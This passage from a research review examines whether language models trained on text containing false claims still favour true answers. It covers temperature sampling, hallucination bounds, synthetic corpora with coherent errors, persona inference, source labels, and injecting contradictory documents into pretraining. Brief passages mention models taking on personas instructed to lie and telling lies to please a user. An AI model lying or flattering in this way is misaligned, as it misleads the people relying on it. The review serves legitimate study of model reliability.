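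Post-training weakens the match. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, but the usual measure of calibration error rose by 13.1%. Nakkiran and colleagues found that writing out a chain of thought before answering also breaks calibration, even in base models. Frequency matching therefore describes base models better than it describes the chatbots people use.

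*The One-Word Census* (2026) shows that finished models' answers can differ greatly from what raw word counts would predict. It collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories. Of the answers the models gave in each category, the most common was also the most frequent word in general text in only 14 categories. Sampling in proportion to word frequency would have given the most common answer an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. This rules out a crude version of frequency matching, but not the version derived above, because how often people write "oak" when asked for a tree can differ from how often they write it in general.

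### How sampling turns frequencies into answers

To sample an answer at temperature $T$, the software first replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches one, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. The table applies the formula to a model that matches the frequencies of four invented corpora.

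| Answers in the corpus | Correct at $T = 1$ | Correct at $T = 0.5$ | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 0.6, four different errors at 0.1 each | 60% | 90% | Always correct |
| Correct 0.6, one coherent error at 0.4 | 60% | 69% | Always correct |
| Correct 0.4, one coherent error at 0.6 | 40% | 31% | Always wrong |
| Correct 0.4, six different errors at 0.1 each | 40% | 73% | Always correct |

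In the top row, the correct answer's share at $T = 0.5$ is $0.36 / (0.36 + 4 \times 0.01) = 0.90$. The first two corpora contain the same amount of false text, but scattered errors are much easier to remove. The correct answer is six times as probable as any one scattered error, and squaring the probabilities makes it 36 times as probable. Its advantage over the coherent error rises only from 1.5 times to 2.25 times.

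In the bottom row, most of the text is wrong, but greedy decoding is still right every time because no single error is as common as the truth. A correct answer from a model trained on a mostly false corpus is therefore not evidence of reasoning unless the errors are consistent with each other. When they are consistent and outnumber the truth, as in the third row, lowering the temperature makes the model less accurate.

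The table treats each answer as a single unit, but temperature acts on tokens, so variation in wording can reduce the majority answer's advantage. Suppose the right answer has a total probability of 60%, split equally between replies that begin with "No" and replies that begin with "There", while the wrong answer has 40% and always begins with "Yes". Greedy decoding will choose "Yes", although the right answer is more probable.

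### Outperforming the authors of the training data

The same arithmetic explains how a model that imitates fallible people can do better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied a model that learns from $k$ experts, all of whom answer the same kinds of question. The model with the lowest loss reproduces the average of their answers:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x),$$

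where $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Sampling from this average at $T = 1$ earns the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's. If three teachers answer each question correctly with probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70%, the model will be right 60% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues proved that the model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, its most probable answers do. Their formal definition of temperature differs slightly from the one above, but it also approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls.

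They proved that this happens in two simple cases. In one, a single expert is usually right but sometimes answers at random. In the other, each expert is right in one area and answers at random elsewhere. In both, the errors are uncorrelated, so low-temperature sampling works like a majority vote in which the mistakes cancel out.

They tested the idea on chess, training separate models on games from the website Lichess by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned only to predict the next characters in a written record of moves, without being shown a board or given the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not play better than the players it was trained on.

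Most of the gain came from a few positions. Compared with sampling at $T = 1$, the low temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its players' moves were less varied. Players rated 1000 may resemble stronger players who make random slips, while players rated 1500 may share the same gaps in understanding. Moves in common positions did become less varied as the rating limit rose, but three models are too few to establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

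The effect can be large when errors are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), simulated experts wrote paragraphs about a network of invented facts, and each expert made errors by randomly substituting a similar person, place or other entity. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At $T = 1$, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. If the experts had shared the same misconception, greedy decoding would have returned it instead of the correct answer.

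### Source inference as Bayesian updating

Zhang and colleagues assumed that every expert is equally likely to have written about any given question. In practice, the context often contains clues about the author, and a model can lower its loss by using them. Write $s$ for the kind of source. The best prediction is then

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_s p(s \mid c)\, p(y \mid s, c), \qquad p(s \mid c) \propto p(c \mid s)\, p(s).$$

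The expression on the right is Bayes' rule. It starts with how common each kind of source is and adjusts for how likely that source was to write the context.

Suppose that careful authors write 30% of the text about a herbal remedy and are right 95% of the time, while enthusiasts write the other 70% and are right 20% of the time. The only alternative to the truth is one popular false claim. Without any clue about the author, the correct claim has a probability of $0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.425$, so greedy decoding gives the false one. Now suppose the context is written in the style of a clinical review, which 80% of the careful authors' texts and 10% of the enthusiasts' texts share. The probability that the author is careful becomes

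$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.77,$$

and the correct claim rises to about 78%. Greedy decoding now gives the right answer, although the false claim is still more common in the corpus as a whole.

In a context without the clinical style, the same calculation gives the correct claim a probability of only about 27%. The training objective rewards the model for identifying the author, which favors true claims only when the author is reliable. In this sense, source inference is a form of frequency matching, with the frequencies taken from texts by similar authors. The persona experiments by Joshi and colleagues start from this idea.

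If experts write mainly about what they know, a model can outperform them all without lowering the temperature. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 50% of the time, a doctor has the opposite record, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each would score 70%. A model that reproduces their combined text would score $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 86\%$. Abreu and colleagues proved that for two experts $a$ and $b$, outperforming both in this way requires

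$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is expert $a$'s expected score on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the chance that $a$ wrote the text in which the question arises. In words, the better expert on a question should tend to be the one who writes more about it.

In experiments by Abreu and colleagues, a model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own areas. The researchers present this as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. But the experts' errors were still random substitutions, so the experiments did not directly test a shared misconception. This remedy could fail against a popular error if enough non-experts wrote about the subject, as they do about vaccines.

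### When one false claim predicts another

Even when a text's style gives no clue to its author's reliability, its earlier claims can. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that recognises this as false could then give a higher probability to a claim that the Earth is flat.

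To study the idea without stylistic clues, they generated sequences of four tokens, $x\; y\; x'\; y'$. The tokens $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and $y$ and $y'$ are the attributes stated for them. Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$ the whole sequence is true, so $y = g(x)$ and $y' = g(x')$. Otherwise the generator draws both attributes at random from the full set $\mathcal{A}$.

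A model that ignores the first statement should give the correct second attribute a probability of $\rho + (1-\rho)/|\mathcal{A}|$. A model that checks $y$ against what it has memorised about $x$ can do better. If the first statement is true, it can be nearly certain of $g(x')$, and if it is false, it should spread its probability over all the attributes. When $\mathcal{A}$ is very large, knowing whether the sequence is true lowers the loss on $y'$ by

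$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho).$$

The saving is one bit when half the sequences are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are true, but even the smaller saving was enough for the model to learn the distinction.

Training went through two phases. With $\rho = 0.99$, a one-layer model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches and predicted them after both true and false statements. At around 7,500 batches, a linear classifier could suddenly detect from the model's internal activations whether the first statement was true. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false statement, so it was using the information about truth to predict falsehoods better.

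In this experiment, the "true" attribute for a subject is the one that appears most often with it in the training data, and the errors are random. If 80% of the sequences about a subject had contained the same false attribute, the model would have memorised that attribute and treated the correct one as a sign of an unreliable text. The mechanism can extend a judgement about one claim to nearby claims, but it can't reveal that a common belief is wrong.

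Whether false claims cluster in ordinary text is less certain. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions with definite labels were "certain-false". The probability that two mentions from the same article were both certain-false was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if they were independent. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that two countries did not sign a treaty would count as certain-false. The figures are therefore only a rough proxy for clusters of misinformation.

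Tests on pretrained models supported the predicted behaviour more directly. Ravfogel and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to complete factual sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct word was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false statements tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences. The direction therefore affects what the model writes, but the result does not show that the model learned this direction from clusters of false claims.

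They also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, saved at different stages of its training. The share of facts it could complete rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 82% at step 80,000, and then only to 88% by the end. The gap between its uncertainty after true contexts and after false ones kept growing for longer. This resembles the two phases, although in Pythia the phases overlapped. The circuit found in the one-layer model did not explain the result in Pythia.

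### Errors that remain when the data are clean

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on hallucinations, by which they mean plausible but false statements, that holds even for an error-free corpus. They considered arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

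$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{Facts}|}{|\text{Possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. The last two terms are usually small.

The bound builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population is missing from a sample. If 20% of the facts in a sample appear only once, about 20% of the next facts drawn from the same source will probably be new. A calibrated model has to assign a similar share of its probability to statements outside its training data. Nearly all of that share goes to falsehoods, because the model cannot distinguish the true statements from the false ones, which are far more numerous.

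The proof assumes that documents are independent samples from a fixed source, that each contains at most one fact and no errors, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. The bound does not predict errors on facts that appear many times or that follow a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship empirically and confirmed its general direction, but the coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data.

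*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to prompts and to models that can reply "I don't know". It compares writing with an easier task, in which a classifier sees an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors and has to say which are which. Any base model can serve as such a classifier if it accepts the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Without prompts, the bound is

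$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model writes errors, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate as a classifier ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $\mathcal{V}$ and $\mathcal{E}$ are the sets of valid and erroneous statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss.

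Birthdays illustrate the bound. If someone's birthday is not in the corpus, the classifier can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. According to the paper, false training data should raise the error rate further, but the paper doesn't analyze this case formally. The theorems therefore establish a minimum error rate for clean data and don't predict how often a model will repeat a conspiracy theory.

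A finished chatbot can avoid these errors because post-training can teach it to abstain, though this makes it less well calibrated. The paper argues that current tests discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining.

Collecting more text is not a complete solution either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used the same framework to show that a model which gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, however large the corpus. But they too assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes reasoning. A model that can add should give "347 + 586 = 933" a much higher probability than "347 + 586 = 934", even if it has seen neither. The theorems therefore apply only to facts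 that a model cannot derive.

### Where correction without derivation stops

A model can correct much of its training data without working out the answers, but each method depends on a particular pattern in the errors. Low-temperature sampling relies on errors that differ from one another, and it fails when one error is more common than the truth. Source inference can help a model give a correct answer that only a minority of sources support, but only if the context points to authors who are reliable on the subject. It misleads the model when an unreliable author writes like a reliable one. Truth co-occurrence lets a model use earlier claims as evidence, but the standard of truth is common belief, and an earlier false claim can make a correct answer less likely. A model can also abstain, which avoids an error but doesn't provide the correct answer.

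None of these methods can produce an answer that no author gave. Abreu and colleagues tested this case by asking a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model questions that required two facts from different experts. This was like asking for the mayor of a country's capital when one expert knows the capital and another knows that city's mayor. The training data contained both facts but never combined them, and it included up to 80,000 examples of similar questions that a single expert could answer.

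The model recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which entities appear together. Rewording the individual facts in the training data raised its score to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%. The experts made no errors, so the experiment did not test whether the model could combine facts from a noisy corpus. The model was also far smaller than current leading models.

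Abreu and colleagues point out that naming the intermediate entity splits the problem into two lookups, each of which some expert could answer. The result could still count as reasoning under the operational definition used earlier, provided that the final answer changes correctly when either fact changes.

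## Small models trained from scratch on contradictory data

In theory, frequency matching gives the lowest loss, but a real model might still favour correct answers when half of its training data is wrong. This is hard to test on web text because nobody knows exactly how often each claim appears in it. Several researchers have instead trained small models on artificial corpora, in which they control which claims are true, how often each appears and who states it.

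### A right and a wrong solution to every problem

In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) argued in March that training favours whatever is easiest to compress, so truth has an advantage only when errors follow no consistent pattern. In a later version, he adopted a stricter measure and withdrew three of his original claims.

Krestnikov's main corpus contains 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct solution for simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x ends in 2x + 15. To create random errors, a program corrupts a step arbitrarily, so the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. To create coherent errors, it applies one false rule to every problem of the same type. If the rule were a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong solution would end in 2x + 5. Krestnikov trained models built like GPT-2, with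 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, and repeated most runs four times from different random starting points.

The usual test compares two solutions to a problem, one correct and one with a sampled error, and counts how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. When errors are random, this test overstates the model's preference for correct solutions. Suppose a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, giving 50% to the correct solution and 10% to each of five possible wrong ones. The correct solution is five times as probable as any wrong one, so the model scores 100% without favouring the truth.

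Krestnikov's replacement, the aggregate share, compares the correct solution with all the wrong ones together:

$$S(x) = \frac{q(y^* \mid x)}{q(y^* \mid x) + \sum_{e \in E(x)} q(e \mid x)}.$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct solution to problem $x$, and $E(x)$ contains every wrong solution that the error program could have produced. Since right and wrong solutions are equally common, a model that matches their frequencies scores exactly 50%.

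With random errors, the pairwise test gave 87.4% for the 86-million-parameter model, but its aggregate share was 59.0%. The model therefore favoured correct solutions by only nine points over their frequency in the training data. The aggregate share was 59.4% on a second corpus, in which each problem appears with either a right or a wrong solution but not both. The table shows the share for all four model sizes.

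| Parameters | Random errors, two solutions per problem | Random errors, one solution per problem | Coherent errors, one solution per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

A model that can't do the algebra gives some probability to wrong answers even if it has never seen any, so the low figures in the first column don't show that small models prefer falsehood. In a related test on a corpus without errors, the smallest model gave correct answers a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. The measure could therefore hide a slight preference for truth in small models. The nine-point effect is established on both corpora at only one model size.

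The effect did not shrink when Krestnikov added more random errors. With four different wrong solutions for each correct one, frequency matching would give the correct solution 20%, but the largest model gave it 36.1%. This result comes from only two runs, but it suggests that a model can learn a rule from a corpus in which most examples break it, as long as they break it in different ways.

Models trained with random errors also solved more problems. With greedy decoding, the largest got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for the same model trained with coherent errors. Part of this gap could arise without any preference for truth, because greedy decoding is more accurate when probability is split among different wrong answers. Neither model solved any multi-step arithmetic problems.

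### When the errors agree

Coherent errors removed the correct solutions' advantage. On the main corpus, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. In the first version, Krestnikov took such figures as a sign that models slightly preferred the false system. But the wrong solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter text tends to have higher probability because it has fewer characters to predict. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

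The same happened with the Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and false paragraphs gave the true one the higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version. With random replacements, a model that only matched frequencies would score the true version higher in almost every pair. Measuring the correct name's share of the probability doesn't work either, because a name has about 2,800 possible replacements even in the simplest paragraphs. An 86-million-parameter model trained only on true paragraphs gave the correct name a share of just 5.6%. The advantage of truth over random errors has therefore not been confirmed in ordinary prose.

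When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions, the models followed the majority. Krestnikov tested this with 3.5-million-parameter models on the corpus with one solution per problem. The models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would prefer the false solution in every pair at both ratios, so the models probably preferred the correct solution in the remaining pairs because of imprecise learning rather than resistance to error.

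Training can favour the truth even over a consistent false rule. In an experiment with a differently constructed false rule, which used a single constant, the correct answer's share ranged from 62.6% in the smallest model to 55.6% in the largest. Krestnikov does not know why the result differed for this rule.

Verification steps may also help. When Krestnikov added them to problems with coherent errors, the smallest model went from preferring the correct solution in 47.2% of pairs to 70.9%, and the largest went from 51.4% to 60.5%. He did not measure the aggregate share in this experiment, so the gain might again come from how the model divides probability among the false answers.

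### Compression or predictability

The original explanation relied on a link between prediction and compression. A model that gives a text a probability of $q$ can encode it in $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a lower prediction loss also means a shorter code. According to the minimum description length principle, the best theory $M$ of some data $D$ minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

which is the length of the theory plus the length of the data once the theory is known. The correct rules of algebra are short, and so is one false rule, but random errors need a separate entry for each problem. This explains why the truth might beat random errors and tie with coherent ones. It also predicts that the truth's advantage should grow steadily as the false system becomes more complicated.

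The first version of the study reported such a trend. Krestnikov trained 3.5-million-parameter models on data with between one and ten false rules, applying a random one to each problem. As the number of rules grew, pair accuracy, which compares the correct answer with a single false one, rose from 46.6% to 88.3%. But the correct answer's aggregate share, measured against all the false answers together, fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The extra rules had only divided the false probability among more answers, making each one less likely. In a second experiment, he lengthened the list of constants in a false rule from one to 64. The correct answer became more likely relative to the particular error in the corpus, but not relative to all the possible errors together.

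Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false system's description. He also withdrew the claims that coherent errors push correct answers below chance and that the advantage over random errors appears at every model size. He keeps compression as one interpretation of the difference between random and coherent errors, but his experiments do not measure compression.

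A later experiment suggests that predictability matters more. Krestnikov made false products by adding an offset to the true product, and varied how easily a model could predict the offset. In one corpus, the offset depended only on the last digit of one number in the problem. In others, it depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, or on all the numbers in a way that the models never learned. He tested models with up to 3.08 billion parameters on problems absent from their training data. If the models matched frequencies, they would again favor the correct answer about 50% of the time.

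| What determines the wrong answer | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% | not tested |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | not tested |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One coherent false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |

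The correct answer had an advantage only when the model could not predict which wrong answer would appear. Compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selected, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability in the 474-million-parameter model, so a share below 50% does not prove that the model came to prefer the false system. The model may have given the correct answer less probability and spread it over other wrong answers. The corpora also contained different problems, and a predictable pattern takes less capacity to store than a random one, so compression could still be part of the explanation.

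If predictability is what counts, a model can learn even an inelegant fringe theory as long as the theory's answers are predictable, for instance because it blames the same culprit for every event. A model would have more trouble learning theories that agree on a conclusion but give unrelated explanations, because it could predict the conclusion but not the explanation.

### The persona hypothesis in an arithmetic world

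Krestnikov's corpora lack the clues to who wrote each solution that the persona hypothesis is about. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), the hypothesis extends 2022 work by Janus and by Andreas, who proposed that language models infer and simulate the agents behind a text. Joshi and colleagues applied the idea to truthfulness in 2023. They proposed that a model infers from context whether an author belongs to a truthful group, and that it can do so only if truthful authors share recognisable features in the training data.

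Their experiments with Alpaca, described earlier, support the first part. The classifier predicted from the question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful. It did no better than guessing when the model had read only the standard instruction before the question, and it improved as the model read more of the question. Joshi and colleagues think the classifier detected the question's style or its false presuppositions, since the answer did not yet exist.

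Training Alpaca on truthful answers improved its TruthfulQA score even on categories of question left out of training. A fifth of the questions was enough for the full gain. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia lowered the score from 39% to 24%, so practice at answering questions does not explain the improvement. The small amount of data needed suggests that training led Alpaca to make more use of something it had already learned.

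To test the second part, Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer models from scratch on equations by invented agents. Every operator had two possible meanings, and the researchers randomly chose one to label as true. An agent that was truthful about an operator used its true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one used it at most 20% of the time. In one corpus, two agents were truthful about all the operators and two about none. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no group of agents was truthful in general.

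A classifier trained on half of the operators then predicted whether the model's answers about the other half would be truthful. It did better when the corpus contained a truthful group. Without one, its results varied widely from run to run.

A second experiment tested whether the model would generalize an agent's truthfulness to an operator it had not seen that agent use. In the training data, three agents used all four operators and four others used only three. When the corpus had a truthful group, the model gave the true answer on the fourth operator for an agent who had been truthful about the first three, and the false answer for one who had been untruthful. Without a truthful group, it gave false answers for the most truthful of the four agents, whose closest match in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

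Source inference can therefore carry trust from one subject to another, but only if sources that are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others. This is only partly true of the web. A medical journal may be reliable on both vaccines and diet, but an eminent physicist may be unreliable on both.

The same models also show how source inference and derivation can work together. Just before they answered, a classifier could read the true answer from their internal activations with 92% to 100% accuracy, and the false answer with 79% to 96%. Its accuracy was under 50% for answers to unrelated operations. The models appear to have worked out both answers and used the agent's identity to choose between them. If larger models do the same, truthful training would only have to change which answer they choose. That would explain why Alpaca needed so few examples.

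### Truth or style

Joshi and colleagues assigned the label "true" at random and made both meanings of an operator about equally hard to compute, so swapping the labels would have produced the same kind of corpus. The models could learn which agents agreed with each other, but nothing in the data marked one group as right. The Alpaca results have a similar limit, because Joshi and colleagues could not identify the features the model used and say the features might be spurious.

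The style of a text may affect which of two conflicting facts a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote biographies of 1,000 invented people that gave conflicting facts in different styles, then trained Llama 2, an already pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on them. The model gave a higher probability to the newspaper version than to the novel version in 63.9% of tests, and to the correctly spelled version than to the misspelled one in 59.5%. It favored newspapers and scientific reports about equally. It still preferred newspapers to novels when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so it was not simply matching the style of the test.

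Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour texts with a particular feature when those texts agree with most other texts. They tested this by attributing biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and adding unattributed biographies that each supported one group. When the groups had equal support, the model showed no preference. When one group had nine supporting texts for every one the other had, the model favoured the better-supported group, even about people for whom there were no supporting texts.

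The same procedure erased the preference for newspaper style when support for the two styles was equal, and reversed it when most texts agreed with the novels. This is strong evidence that the model could be trained to favor either style, but less direct evidence about how the original preference arose, because Li and colleagues changed the model after pretraining.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) removed style altogether and marked statements with one of two random strings. Each statement said that a made-up alias stood for a famous person, such as Cleopatra. Statements with the first string agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the second did not. They then trained the model on new statements, some with each string, but with no questions to check them against.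 The model absorbed more from the statements marked with the string that had been reliable.

The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on statements marked with a new string than on those marked with the reliable one, which is hard to explain. Still, the experiment shows that a record of agreement can affect what a model learns later, as well as what it writes in a given context.

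None of these experiments separates truth from agreement with other text, because the corpus was the model's only standard. If many sources copied the same mistake, a model that relies on agreement would learn to rely on those sources.

Some researchers have looked in larger models for a representation of truth that stays the same across personas. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to speak as historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They measured its activations on a scale from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones. Claims that are false today but that the figure would have accepted moved up by only 0.05, although the model readily asserted them. This fits the idea that a persona affects what a model says more than what it treats as true.

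But these measurements may not isolate truth either. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) warns that such classifiers probably detect a mixture of objective truth and widely accepted belief. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), the classifier's reading reversed when a Gemma model took on personas instructed to lie, with smaller effects in a Qwen model. The classifiers also transfer unevenly between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found good transfer among five types of truth but not from lies told to please a user. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the classifiers perform worse when judging a statement takes several steps, which is where derivation would matter most.

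Researchers have since extended the persona hypothesis to chatbots in general. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view in which post-training assembles an assistant from fragments of many authors' personas. On this view, the assistant could inherit an author's careful style along with values or mistakes its developers never chose.

### Junk data and source labels

If models can learn which sources to trust, labelling the sources should help. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) ran an early test of this in *Physics of Language Models*, where they measured how many facts small models could store. They trained the models on invented biographies, one-eighth of them useful and the rest junk. The useful facts appeared 100 times each. The junk came from a pool of 100 million people, so most of its facts appeared once or not at all.

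The junk data reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, capacity fell by only a factor of two, even though nothing in the training data explained the token. Junk that repeated the same facts about only 1,000 people did no harm.

The experiment shows that a model wastes some of its training on facts it will never see again, and that a label helps it avoid this. The result is often relevant to debates about data quality, but the junk biographies were as true in their invented world as the rest of the data, and none contradicted a useful one. The experiment therefore did not test whether a label would help a model choose between two contradictory claims.

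Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried labels on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the domains out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

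The model did equally well when Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, so the names themselves did not matter. The strings only marked which documents came from the same domain. Labels as broad as "org" helped less. Domain labels raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training an ordinary model on more text raised it to 37.8%, so there is little sign that the labels improved truthfulness in particular.

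Gao and colleagues tested a model on common-sense questions with real domain names in the prompt. It scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, and 54.7% with no address. The questions were the same each time, so the difference is good evidence of source inference. The model already had most of the ability to answer better, and the trivia site's address helped the model use it.

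Later papers partly agree on which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up training, but quality scores and broad topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) concluded that other labels can also help if they are detailed enough. However, in experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden source from a short prompt. Training that always supplies the source of a text gives a model less practice at inferring it. This matters because most users' questions are short and unlabeled.

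### From toy corpora to the web

Artificial corpora are best at disproving general claims. Correct algebra did not beat every coherent false rule, so next-token prediction does not always favour truth. Artificial corpora can also show that a mechanism is possible, as with the agents whose reliability carried over to a new operator, but not how much it contributes to the answers of a model trained on the web.

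The size of an effect may differ even between small models. In Krestnikov's tests on new problems, a 418-million-parameter model with the newer Qwen3 design gave correct answers a share of 56.8% against random errors, while a GPT-2-style model of almost the same size reached 51.2%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

Toy corpora also lack much of what makes web text difficult. Joshi and colleagues named the agent at the start of every equation, whereas a model trained on the web usually has to infer the author from the writing. Their truthful agents were right about nearly everything, and the model had only two answers to choose from. On the web, a popular error may be easier to learn than the truth because it is simpler, or harder because its supporters keep changing the details.

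The largest difference between these small models and leading ones may be in reasoning ability. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models could not complete sums with several steps, so they had little chance of detecting that a false rule contradicted something else they had learned. A leading model can work out many such answers for itself, but experiments on models this small cannot show whether that ability makes it more resistant to coherent errors during training.

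Experiments on already trained models show that sources matter outside toy settings. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models invented documents that contradicted each other and found that a source's characteristics affected which document the models followed. The models' stated preferences among sources often differed from their choices. The study tested how models respond to a prompt rather than how they learn from a corpus, so it can't show whether the same preferences operate during pretraining.

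## False documents added to real training text

Krestnikov trained his models only on artificial corpora. In a model trained on ordinary text, a false claim competes with whatever else the model has learned about the subject. Some researchers study this by mixing false documents into web text and pretraining a model on the result. Because pretraining is expensive, others continue pretraining a finished model on a smaller set of documents.

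### How much false text changes the answers

*CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of continued pretraining. The researchers took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced one entity in each with another of the same type. They used a language model to write passages supporting each version in the style of an encyclopaedia, a book or a news report. They then trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1.06 billion tokens of this material, with original and conflicting passages in ratios of 2:1, 1:1 or 2:3, and gave them multiple-choice questions on facts they had learned before this training. When a third of the material conflicted, original answers fell by 41.5% in a Llama model and by 37.6% in Mistral-7B, and they fell further as the share of conflicting passages rose.

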